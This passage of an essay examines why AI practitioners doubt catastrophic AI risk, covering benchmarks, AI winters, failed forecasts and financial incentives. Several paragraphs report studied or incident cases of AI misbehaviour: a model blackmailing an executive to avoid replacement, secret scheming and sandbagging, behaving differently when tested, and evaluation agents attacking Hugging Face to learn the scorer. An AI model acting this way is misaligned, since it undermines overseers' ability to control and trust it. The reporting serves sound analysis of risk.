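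Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, described the wider divide in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take what he calls the engineering approach to safety start from problems that current systems already have and expect some of them to get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach think about the limit of very advanced systems and are willing to use thought experiments about behavior that no current system is capable of. Steinhardt came from the engineering side and thought the typical machine learning researcher had almost no sympathy for the philosophy side.

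Steinhardt concluded on empirical grounds that engineers should take thought experiments more seriously. Larger models had repeatedly done things that smaller ones couldn't, so measurements of current systems are an uncertain guide to future ones. That record gives grounds for considering hazards that current systems don't show. Steinhardt also thought that philosophers underrated data.

Some participants in the debate think the filter works even earlier. On their account, many researchers have no probability for extinction by AI because they never consider it a possible outcome. If a survey asks for a number, they supply one but don't use it afterwards. This would explain how a researcher could give extinction a 10 per cent chance in a questionnaire and then carry on as before. It also fits the experiment in which a different answer format lowered the estimates by a factor of nearly a million.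 But people also ignore risks they sincerely believe in, such as those of smoking. A better test would be to ask the same researchers again a month later, in a different format, and see whether their answers were similar.

If the account is right, these researchers are no more skeptics than the Nordic experts who declined to give an estimate.

### "Not shown" and "shown to be improbable"

It is sensible not to believe an untested claim, but it is a mistake to conclude that the claim is unlikely just because nobody has shown it to be true, since that conclusion also needs evidence.

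A clean test result is evidence against a hazard only if the test would probably have revealed it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain type of system is dangerous. She runs a test that never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. How far her estimate should fall depends on how often the test detects a real danger.

| Chance that the test detects a real danger | Her estimate after a clean result |
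|---|---|
| 0% (or there is no test) | 10% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

If no test has been run, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so someone whose estimate is 10 per cent should keep it there. If she lets it drift towards 1 per cent, she is assuming that the system would have passed.

Even a good test can miss rare failures more easily than people tend to assume. A system that fails once in every 333 tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 independent test runs without a failure, so a developer who sees no failures in 1,000 runs can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a system handling a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure when the hazard would come from a system that doesn't exist yet.

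None of this determines what probability of catastrophe the researcher should start with. She may think that alarming stories about technology are usually wrong and start at one in a million instead of 10 per cent. Her skepticism then rests on the record of such stories, and she can defend it by defending that record, but the lack of a test gives it no further support.

What counts as caution depends on the decision. In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, gave the example of a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes the bridge will get half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes it will get ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. Machine learning researchers are cautious like the accountant when they refuse to claim more for a program than its benchmark score supports. To be cautious like the engineer, they would have to consider what happens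 if the program turns out to be much more powerful than they expected.

### The case for demanding tests

The demand for tests has protected the field from excessive enthusiasm. Before benchmarks, a charismatic researcher could attract money for years with an impressive demonstration. These demonstrations often used "toy" problems, small puzzles that were supposed to show how a method would handle larger ones. But the number of possibilities to search can grow exponentially with the size of a problem, and methods that solved the puzzles often failed outside them. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early AI researcher, called the expectation that success on the puzzles would carry over "the fallacy of the first step". Arguments that extrapolate from a chatbot misbehaving in a laboratory to human extinction may involve the same fallacy.

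Practitioners have also seen persuasive theoretical warnings fail to come true. According to statistical theory, access to test data should be restricted, because people who keep checking their work against the same test will start to fit its quirks. Practitioners put the data on the internet anyway, and *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". Under classical theory, a model also shouldn't be too complicated for its data. As a theorist told Koch and Peterson, the field just made its networks bigger, "And somehow nothing bad happened." A researcher who has seen this may reasonably trust an experiment over a clever argument that something must go wrong.

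Some versions of the risk argument are also very hard to test. If an AI system behaves badly, that confirms the worry, and if it behaves well, it may be pretending. A hypothesis that predicts both outcomes is not supported by either. Anyone can invent frightening stories with this structure, and investigating all of them would leave researchers little time for other work. A fair way to choose which ones to investigate is to ask their proponents what observation would count against them.

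In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a careful modern defence of the demand for measurable evidence, though they argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to usefulness in real work. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, with people keeping control of it. They classify catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that we don't know whether its true value is zero and further observation might tell us. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements removed the doubt. For risks like this they recommend gathering evidence and making society more resilient, and they oppose drastic restrictions that would cause harms of their own.

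This position distinguishes "not shown" from "improbable". Before the astronomers took their further measurements, it would have been wrong to call the asteroid harmless, and nobody sensible suggested that they stop looking. Narayanan and Kapoor do think that misaligned AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they argue for this separately, for instance by saying that organisations won't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable in less important ones. Practitioners who follow them have reasons that others can examine, unlike those who say only that there is no evidence.

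The lessons from benchmarks also have limits. When statistical theory gave bad advice about large networks, researchers could ignore it with little risk, because a bad network would only have scored badly. They couldn't learn about an uncontrollable system by the same trial and error. Practitioners do trust some extrapolation. Companies have spent billions on the expectation that larger networks will keep scoring higher, and an Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement. That confidence is based on measured trends, but the same trends point towards more capable systems, and the argument for catastrophic risk starts from the prospect of such systems.

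Someone also has to take an untested claim seriously before a test can exist. In 1969 John Pierce, an eminent Bell Labs executive, compared the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funding for speech recognition research largely stopped until DARPA organised its contests. The people who built the benchmark for those contests had to work on the problem before there were good scores to justify it.

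### When hazards acquire scores

If the lack of tests explains much of the skepticism, practitioners' views should change once researchers can measure the hazards. But if practitioners are skeptical because they are defending their field against outsiders, they might dismiss the new tests as they dismissed the old arguments, and any who have a financial interest in avoiding alarm would still have that interest.

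Researchers have been building such tests for several years. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite a survey in which about 46 per cent of the AI safety benchmarks dated from 2023. Many of these tests concern ordinary faults such as toxic language, but more recent ones address deception directly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models in invented companies whose plans conflicted with the models' goals. In one scenario, the model had compromising information about the executive who was about to replace it, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs.

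In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often OpenAI's models secretly withheld or distorted information that mattered to a task. Anti-scheming training reduced o3's rate from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The result gives both sides some support, because a hazard that had seemed philosophical could be measured, and engineers then reduced it much as Gates's more relaxed interviewees had expected.

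The scores should be read cautiously because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested. Schoen and colleagues likewise found that awareness of testing accounted for part of the improvement they measured. This undermines the inference that worked for MNIST, because the test cases no longer represent cases outside the test. Eriksson and colleagues mention the related problem of "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms on a test of its abilities. These tests also share the weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition at all.

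Evidence from outside the laboratory came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face is a company that hosts many of the datasets and models on which the benchmark cycle depends. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

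The intrusion is the kind of evidence practitioners already accept, because it left records that outsiders could examine. It shows that AI agents can act together against a real target that nobody authorised them to attack. It doesn't show that such agents could cause a catastrophe, which would take a further argument about more capable systems. A skeptic could consistently accept every fact about the incident and reject that argument. Practitioners will therefore probably become more worried about losing control of current agents first, and about extinction later or not at all.

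It is unknown whether their views have changed, because no published survey appears to have asked comparable groups of researchers the same question before and after the intrusion. The rise in AI Impacts' median came from answers given in December 2024, before the intrusion. The Cybernews poll came afterwards, but it has no earlier round for comparison. AI Impacts could learn more by repeating its questions unchanged and asking respondents which of the new tests they had read. Even then, alarming headlines and rapid gains in AI ability could also explain a rise. If the filter were the main cause, researchers who rely most on benchmarks should have changed their views more than those who already took thought experiments seriously.

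A large shift would show that practitioners' skepticism responded to evidence, which would be to their credit in one respect. Premise (P), that the common causes would have produced much the same skepticism even if the risk were large, would then be false for the period in which good tests existed. It would look more plausible for the years before, because researchers who dismissed the risk on the grounds that no test had shown it would have done so whether or not the risk was large. If a thousand of them had said this in 2016, we would have learned only that there was no test, and one researcher could have told us that.

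The same discount would apply to their new concern. If a thousand researchers became worried after reading the same two experiments and the same incident report, an error in the experiments would mislead them all. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if some of them had repeated the experiments or looked for flaws in the design, as they routinely do with a new leaderboard result. For the same reason, the opinion of a researcher who has examined the deception tests closely and still thinks the risk is small is better evidence than that of one who thought so before there were any tests to examine.

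## Memories of failed promises

Researchers who won't worry without evidence can also point to the field's history. Their predecessors promised thinking machines several times and failed to deliver them. Funding and confidence then collapsed, in periods known as AI winters. Someone who knows this history may hear a warning about superhuman AI as one more inflated claim about what AI can do.

### What the founders promised

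In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. For the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources and dated the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. Some of the founders thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand intelligence in general. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could do little besides play chess.

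Muehlhauser thinks that people often exaggerate this record. He points out that Simon expected people to keep a "comparative advantage" in many jobs. The forecast was still not modest, because people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, quotes another passage from 1960 in which Simon expected machines that could take over every human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years".

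Muehlhauser has a better case with a notorious 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Many of the founders' colleagues were also less optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years, which turned out to be right.

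### What failed afterwards

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt designed the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to recognise images by adjusting 512 weights. Talk of "neurons" implied that it worked much like a brain. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns. Computer scientists came to treat all neural networks as discredited, although the result applied only to those with a single layer. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, reports that the major textbooks of the period left neural networks out. One from 1983 dismissed them in two sentences because no attempt had met with "any degree of success". Adding layers removed the limitation, and in 1986 three researchers showed in Nature how to train multilayer networks. In this case, researchers'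 distrust of bold claims had led them away from the method behind today's AI.

The next setback was a 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill for the UK's Science Research Council. Lighthill accepted work on industrial automation and on how brains function, but opposed funding a new science of machine intelligence that would unite them. The British government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. Haigh writes that the council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one laboratory, at Edinburgh. AI researchers had presented narrow achievements as steps towards general intelligence, which left them vulnerable to critics who disputed that connection.

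Many accounts date the first AI winter from this report, but Haigh doubts that there was such a winter. SIGART, a society for people interested in AI, had 1,241 members when the report appeared and about 3,500 five years later. American military money did become harder to get, because Congress restricted it in 1973, and this hurt a few elite laboratories most. Researchers at those laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so the field may remember the decade as bad for everyone.

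Historians agree that there was a winter in the late 1980s. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. The computer maker DEC boasted that two such systems saved it more than 40 million dollars a year. But expert systems were unreliable on cases outside their rules, couldn't learn, and needed constant maintenance. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. DARPA, which had returned to AI on a large scale in 1983, abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money to high-performance computing. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 until about 1999.

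Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, writes that the most obvious lesson of this episode is for AI researchers to be careful about their claims. Many seem to have gone further and stopped discussing general AI. Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, complained that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence and that researchers had retreated into specialised subproblems. Krueger described the field of 2012 in much the same way.

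### The panel of 1984

AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter", while the field was still booming. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains the transcript of a panel at the 1984 AAAI conference. Drew McDermott of Yale opened by describing "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field. He sketched a worst case in which the big government projects failed, every startup collapsed and researchers hurriedly renamed their work. He thought this unlikely, but much of it was happening by the end of the decade.

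Another panellist, Roger Schank, recalled a colleague telling him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now suspected that fifty might not be enough.

Schank had learned that getting machines to understand language was harder than he had thought, which is evidence about AI. McDermott advised researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public so that the money wouldn't disappear. This was advice about what to say, and even someone who privately expected general AI within ten years would have had the same reason to follow it. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility. If they were mainly protecting their funding, we can infer little from their silence about what they believed,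 let alone about what was true.

Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at Science, told the panel that exaggerated fears were the "flip side" of exaggerated expectations. The people he had met feared for their privacy, their jobs and their control over their own lives. He said there was no point in dismissing these fears as neurotic, and that AI researchers should care about the effects of their work as physicists care about arms control. Researchers who accept his link between fears and expectations may still discount the fears along with the hype.

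### The argument from past failures

A skeptic who appeals to this history is arguing roughly as follows.

1. Past claims that general AI was imminent were false.
2. The present claim resembles them.
3. Therefore the present claim is probably false.

This is base-rate reasoning, which estimates how likely a claim is from how often similar claims have come true. Premise 1 is correct, but the same would be true of any invention that hasn't arrived yet. For example, in early 1903, every forecast of powered flight whose date had passed had also failed.

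The number of failures therefore matters. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, estimates the chance that the next forecast succeeds as

(past successes + 1) / (past forecasts + 2).

Muehlhauser's collection of 65 published forecasts includes only five from before 1971, all by the earliest AI scientists. If all five failed, the rule gives the next forecast a 1/7 chance of coming true, or about 14 per cent. But several of these scientists worked together and held similar theories of intelligence, so their failures had a shared source and should be discounted in the same way that critics discount practitioners' agreement. If we count the five as a single failure, the chance rises to 1/3.

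The other 60 forecasts in the collection add little evidence. Forty-one of them come from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s or from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012, and many of their dates had not arrived when Muehlhauser wrote. Most early AI papers gave no forecast, so the published ones probably over-represent the optimists. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* adds that old long-range forecasts are often too imprecise to score. For example, Simon said in 1957 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in a visible future", but he gave no date by which to check the forecast.

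The answer also depends on which past claims one treats as similar. Haigh notes that computer scientists of the same era made overly optimistic predictions about graphics, databases and scientific computation, which the field eventually met and surpassed. Compared with those predictions, a bold claim about computers looks premature rather than false. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* compares AI with cryptocurrencies, though it grants that AI has more substance. Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, recalls people who staked their careers on AI when he thought it a bad bet, and who turned out to be right. His examples are people who became prominent, so they are not a fair sample, and neither are the founders' worst predictions.

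Grouping forecasts by their basis is a less arbitrary way to choose a class. The founders reasoned from a theory of intelligence, whereas many present forecasters extend measured trends. Some older forecasts also extended trends. Muehlhauser's collection has only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, and all three projected the growth of computing power until machines matched the human brain. They assumed that ability would follow from hardware. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* criticized a text on AI's rapid progress for the same assumption, comparing it to the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which human-level intelligence follows once a chip has as many transistors as the brain has neurons.

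The complaint is weaker against forecasts that extend a trend in what AI systems can do, because such a trend measures ability and not just hardware. Another of Field's respondents rejected all extrapolation, arguing that anyone who could predict from trends would be rich from the stock market. Trends do end, but that objection would also rule out most engineering forecasts, and it doesn't help predict when this trend will end.

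Short-range forecasts about AI have a better record than the founders' predictions. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned some from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites an analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards expecting faster progress than occurred. Experts have also erred in the other direction. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them. This record gives no strong reason to presume that a short-range forecast of rapid progress is false. But a good record over a few years doesn't guarantee that the much longer extrapolation from current trends to general AI is sound.

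### Dates and dangers

All these failures concern when powerful AI will arrive. The chance that it causes a catastrophe by some year is

(chance that it exists by then) × (chance of catastrophe if it does).

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that powerful AI will be built by a given year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe if built. Her estimate of the overall risk is then 8 per cent. She reads about the AI winters and lowers the first figure to 10 per cent, which reduces the overall risk to 2 per cent. The collapse of expert systems gives her no reason to change the second figure, because nobody had built a system powerful enough to test it. If she concludes from this history only that powerful AI will arrive later, she should still estimate the risk at 8 per cent for some later year.

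In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that once people had a good enough machine, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. He was wrong about the dates, but that doesn't show that he was wrong about what such a machine could do.

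The history can still bear on danger indirectly. If powerful AI is many decades away, people will have more time to make it safe, and it becomes easier to defend the milder kind of risk skepticism, which holds that the danger is too distant to deserve attention now. Someone who distrusts AI practitioners because they have been wrong so often also has reason to doubt their reassurances, not only their promises. The most substantive early critic of AI was an outsider, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who published his attack in 1965. Muehlhauser expected it to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct. AI researchers of the time hardly responded to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

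Senator wants researchers to remember the expert systems bust, but he doesn't dismiss the risk. He writes that we can't rule out achieving general AI by scaling up current methods, or a superhuman intelligence that threatens humanity. He considers this an extreme outcome and thinks a more moderate one is far more likely.

### How the lesson reaches people who were not there

Direct memories of a setback soon become rare in a growing field. Even if nobody had left SIGART, about 65 per cent of its 1978 members would have joined after Lighthill's report. The academics in Field's survey had worked in machine learning for a median of about five years, so the typical one started around 2020, three decades after the funding cuts. Such researchers can know the winters only from teachers, reviewers, books and stories.

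Textbooks taught some of these lessons. Haigh found that the eight people who wrote seven early AI textbooks all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, and that three had written their doctorates under Minsky. A student elsewhere could easily pick up the low opinion of neural networks without reading the proof behind it. Krueger's 2009 lecture passed on a similar verdict 40 years after Minsky and Papert's book. But researchers can also forget their field's history. When Haigh was a student at Manchester in 1994, the professor who led its AI group described neural networks as the most recent of AI's few successes, though they go back to the field's earliest days.

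Enthusiasts of AI history keep retelling it. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay in AI Magazine, presents the expert systems boom as a forerunner of the excitement about machine learning. A blog post, *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (2019), uses remarks from the 1984 panel to describe how many AI researchers felt 35 years later. Haigh thinks online summaries did more than scholarly histories to spread the story of a winter in the 1970s. Such summaries tend to keep the embarrassing predictions and leave out the 42 per cent who expected to wait more than 50 years.

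Senator, however, sees "minimal awareness" of earlier booms and busts among AI researchers today. He offers no survey, but if he is right, knowledge of that history can't explain much current skepticism. Younger researchers could plausibly have picked up a distaste for bold claims from reviewers without learning where it came from, but this would be hard to distinguish from ordinary scientific caution.

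If living through a winter makes people skeptical, older researchers should be more skeptical than younger ones. Field gives respondents' years of experience but reports their opinions by occupation. The academics, who had the most experience, agreed slightly more than industry staff that general AI is too far away to worry about (an average of 3.18 against 2.93 on a five-point scale). They agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.27 against 3.57). This pattern would be expected if memories of failure affected beliefs about when general AI will arrive more than beliefs about its danger. But there were only about 14 industry respondents, so differences this small could easily be due to chance, and academics differ from industry staff in many ways besides experience.

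Individual careers don't fit the prediction well. Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both worked on neural networks when they were unpopular, and helped build the same check-reading system at Bell Labs in the 1990s. LeCun now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, while Bengio warns that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. People who kept working on neural networks might also have learned that skeptics are often wrong. A fairer test would compare these people with researchers of the same age who had worked on expert systems, but it would still miss anyone who left the field because they were disillusioned by the winter.

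### Complaints about hype

Some researchers do bring up hype unprompted. When the UCL team asked researchers what worried them most about AI, 5.1 per cent gave answers classed as hype, compared with 3.4 per cent for existential risk. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Like Waldrop, this person treats the hopes and the fears as related exaggerations.

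The 5.1 per cent figure for hype can't measure the influence of the winters, because people can dislike exaggerated advertising without knowing about the winters. Hype also wasn't necessarily each person's main worry, since the percentages for all the topics add up to about 137, and many answers must therefore have counted under more than one. Only 1.0 per cent worried that progress might slow or stall. If memories of the winters strongly influenced researchers, one might have expected more of them to mention the possibility of another.

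### One record, cited many times

The founders' failed forecasts are evidence, and anyone who learns of them for the first time should become more doubtful about the next forecast. But a thousand researchers who cite these failures are citing the same few events, so together they add no more evidence than one of them would. An outsider who already knows the history should not become any more doubtful when she hears it from them.

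Veterans of earlier AI projects may have evidence beyond the field's shared record of failed promises. Terry Winograd's 1971 program SHRDLU answered complicated questions about a tabletop of toy blocks in fluent English, and many researchers hoped that its methods would extend to ordinary language. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never robust, even when the subject was its blocks. A veteran of such a project knows how a demonstration can hide a system's limits, and can look for the same tricks in a current system. If she hasn't looked, she is relying on the same record as everyone else, but if she looks and finds them, her doubt is a fresh judgment about that system and deserves separate weight.

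## Employers, money and careers

A researcher who doesn't remember an AI winter may still have a financial reason to believe AI is safe. She may work for a company that would lose money if governments restricted AI, own shares in it, or hope to work there. Critics of risk skepticism often point this out. Other critics say that worried researchers have a financial motive too, because calling a technology powerful enough to kill everyone makes it attractive to investors. Neither suggestion explains much without an account of how money would change researchers' opinions.

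### Four routes from interest to opinion

Money can change people's beliefs through motivated reasoning, in which they search hard for flaws in unwelcome conclusions and accept welcome ones with little scrutiny. A researcher with shares in her employer might check every step of a paper on deceptive AI models but read only the summary of a reassuring one. Her skepticism would be sincere, so she would express it even in an anonymous survey.

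Funders can change what researchers believe without making anyone reason badly. Suppose companies pay for a hundred studies of how to make AI more capable and one study of whether people could lose control of it. Researchers who weigh the published evidence fairly will know far more about capability than about control. The same will be true of researchers who take no company money, because they read the same journals.

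An engineer may be worried about catastrophic AI risk but keep quiet because her manager decides whether to promote her. Colleagues who hear nobody express concern may then conclude that nobody is concerned, so her silence can affect what they believe. An anonymous survey should reveal her own view if she trusts that it is anonymous.

Hiring can sort people by their views without changing what anyone believes or says. If a company prefers applicants who are optimistic about AI, or if worried people don't apply, its staff will be more optimistic than the profession as a whole.

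Each route would be supported by different evidence. If staff sound less worried about catastrophic risk in public than in anonymous surveys, they are probably keeping their concerns quiet. Motivated reasoning is a plausible cause if they become less worried after joining a company, but hiring is the better explanation if they already had little worry when they applied. The effect of funders' choice of topics is the hardest to detect, because it may not produce any difference between company staff and everyone else.

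### Drug trials and toxicologists

Medical researchers have good data on how sponsors' money affects research. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled comparisons between industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices and other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if 60 of 100 independent studies reported favourable results for a treatment, we would expect about 76 of 100 sponsored studies to do so.

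The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers had assigned patients to treatments properly. The difference therefore probably comes from other choices, such as what a company compares its drug with or which results it publishes. The wording of the conclusions also matters, since they agreed with the results less often in the sponsored studies.

AI companies could likewise choose tests that their models will pass. But Anthropic researchers ran and published the blackmail experiment in which the company's model did badly. This shows that companies sometimes fund research that produces unwelcome results, but it doesn't rule out a sponsorship effect, because we don't know what else companies have found but not published.

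The argument from shared culture concerns opinions, so a survey of experts is a closer parallel than drug trials, which measure treatments. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked toxicologists about the risks of chemicals. According to a shorter account of the study, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology completed the questionnaire, and those who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did.

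Among toxicologists, 22 per cent of those in industry, 48.9 per cent of those in academia and 52.7 per cent of those in government agreed that if a study finds that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure that it will cause cancer in humans.

Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the question in Canada in 1993 and in Britain in 1994, and reported the results in *Intuitive Toxicology II* and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996). Both surveys also included a more general statement, that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each.

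| Country and employer | Animal reactions predict human reactions | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, industry | 68.2 | 42.1 | −26.1 |
| Canada, universities | 71.7 | 58.3 | −13.4 |
| Canada, government | 68.4 | 56.4 | −12.0 |
| Britain, industry | 51.7 | 29.7 | −22.0 |
| Britain, universities | 36.9 | 39.3 | +2.4 |
| Britain, government | 50.0 | 35.2 | −14.8 |

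The last column is more revealing than the differences between employers on either statement. In Canada, industry toxicologists trusted animal tests about as much as academics did, and in Britain they trusted them more. But their confidence fell furthest when the test had found cancer, as one would expect from people who apply stricter standards to unwelcome results.

One would expect the same result if industry toxicologists knew more about the tests. Among British respondents, 85.5 per cent agreed that animal studies overestimate the cancer risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Industry staff did more testing than academics, so they may have understood this problem better. They were also more often men, and in these surveys men rated most risks lower than women did. The British sample included roughly 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics, so chance alone could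 produce the 9.6-percentage-point difference between them on the cancer statement.

Even in the American survey, where the difference was largest, about half of the academics and government employees did not agree that cancer in animals means cancer in humans. An employer's interest might explain why industry toxicologists were more doubtful than their colleagues, but not why doubt was so common outside industry.

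One could run a similar test on practitioners without knowing the true risk of AI. They would be asked how well laboratory tests predict an AI model's behavior in ordinary use, and then asked the same about a test in which the model deceived its operators. If company staff generally trusted laboratory tests but lost more confidence than other researchers when the result was alarming, motivated reasoning would become a more plausible explanation of their skepticism.

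### Company staff and academics

If company money makes practitioners skeptical about catastrophic risk, company staff should be more skeptical than academics. The large UCL survey does not support this prediction. Karanam reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their greatest worry. The groups could still differ in how likely they think it is, since respondents were asked only for their greatest worry.

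Nearly a quarter of the survey answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use of AI. Karanam notes that this emphasis on users matches recent calls from technology enthusiasts to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. Blaming users is convenient for developers, so comparing these answers by employer might be a better test of self-interest than comparing worries about extinction. But respondents also criticised companies. The share who named concentration of power or development for profit was within half a percentage point of the share who named existential risk.

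Field's much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has the result that best fits the prediction. Its few industry respondents agreed more strongly than the academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that difference runs from about −0.4 to 1.0. Field would have needed about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3.

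The other statements don't show a consistent pattern either. Industry respondents agreed more that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (3.50 against 3.09), and less that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (3.71 against 3.95). Academics agreed more that general AI is too far away to worry about, that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (2.93 against 2.71), and that safety work often wastes time (2.29 against 1.86). Respondents also couldn't describe themselves as both industry staff and safety researchers, so a worried person on a company's safety team probably didn't count as industry. That would make the industry group look more skeptical than company staff are.

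In the 25 interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, academics were more skeptical than the other interviewees that progress would become explosive. These comparisons give little reason to think that working for a company makes a large difference to practitioners' views on catastrophic risk.

### Why academics are a poor control group

A small difference between the groups doesn't show that money has no influence, because academics depend on the companies too. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured part of this dependence in a 2023 Science article. Nearly 70 per cent of people who completed AI doctorates in 2020 went into industry, up from 21 per cent in 2004. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Industry built 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, compared with 11 per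 cent in 2010.

These figures cover jobs, co-authors and models, so they don't measure the share of academics' grants that comes from companies. Even a professor who has never taken a company grant may need a company's models for her experiments, and her students will probably want jobs there.

The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Suppose company money lowers an employee's concern by *d* points, and the average academic is exposed to a fraction *s* of the same influence. The survey will then find a difference of

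*d* × (1 − *s*).

If *d* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the difference is only 0.1 points. Detecting it would take about 2,200 people in each group if answers varied as much as those in Field's survey. If academics are exposed to the full influence, there is no difference, however large *d* is. A finding of no difference could therefore mean either that company money has no effect or that it affects both groups equally.

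In toxicology, government scientists served as a comparison group. The nearest equivalent in AI may be the staff of public bodies that test AI systems, but many of them presumably took the job because they were already worried. A more useful comparison would be with researchers in neighbouring subjects, such as statisticians who rely on public grants and don't need large models. Their training would also differ from that of machine learning researchers, so a study would have to compare several such groups.

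Academics can also have a financial incentive to find extinction risk credible. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, predicted in Undark in 2023 that efforts to reduce the risk would include donations to computer science laboratories willing to talk about the distant future in the approved way.

### Skepticism as a political tool

In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, examined whether people might use skepticism about superintelligence for political ends. He calls skepticism "politicized" when people express it in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His main precedent is the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted the idea that scientists hadn't settled whether smoking causes cancer. Companies later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. Such campaigns can succeed without changing scientists' minds,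 because they aim to persuade officials and the public that it is too early to regulate.

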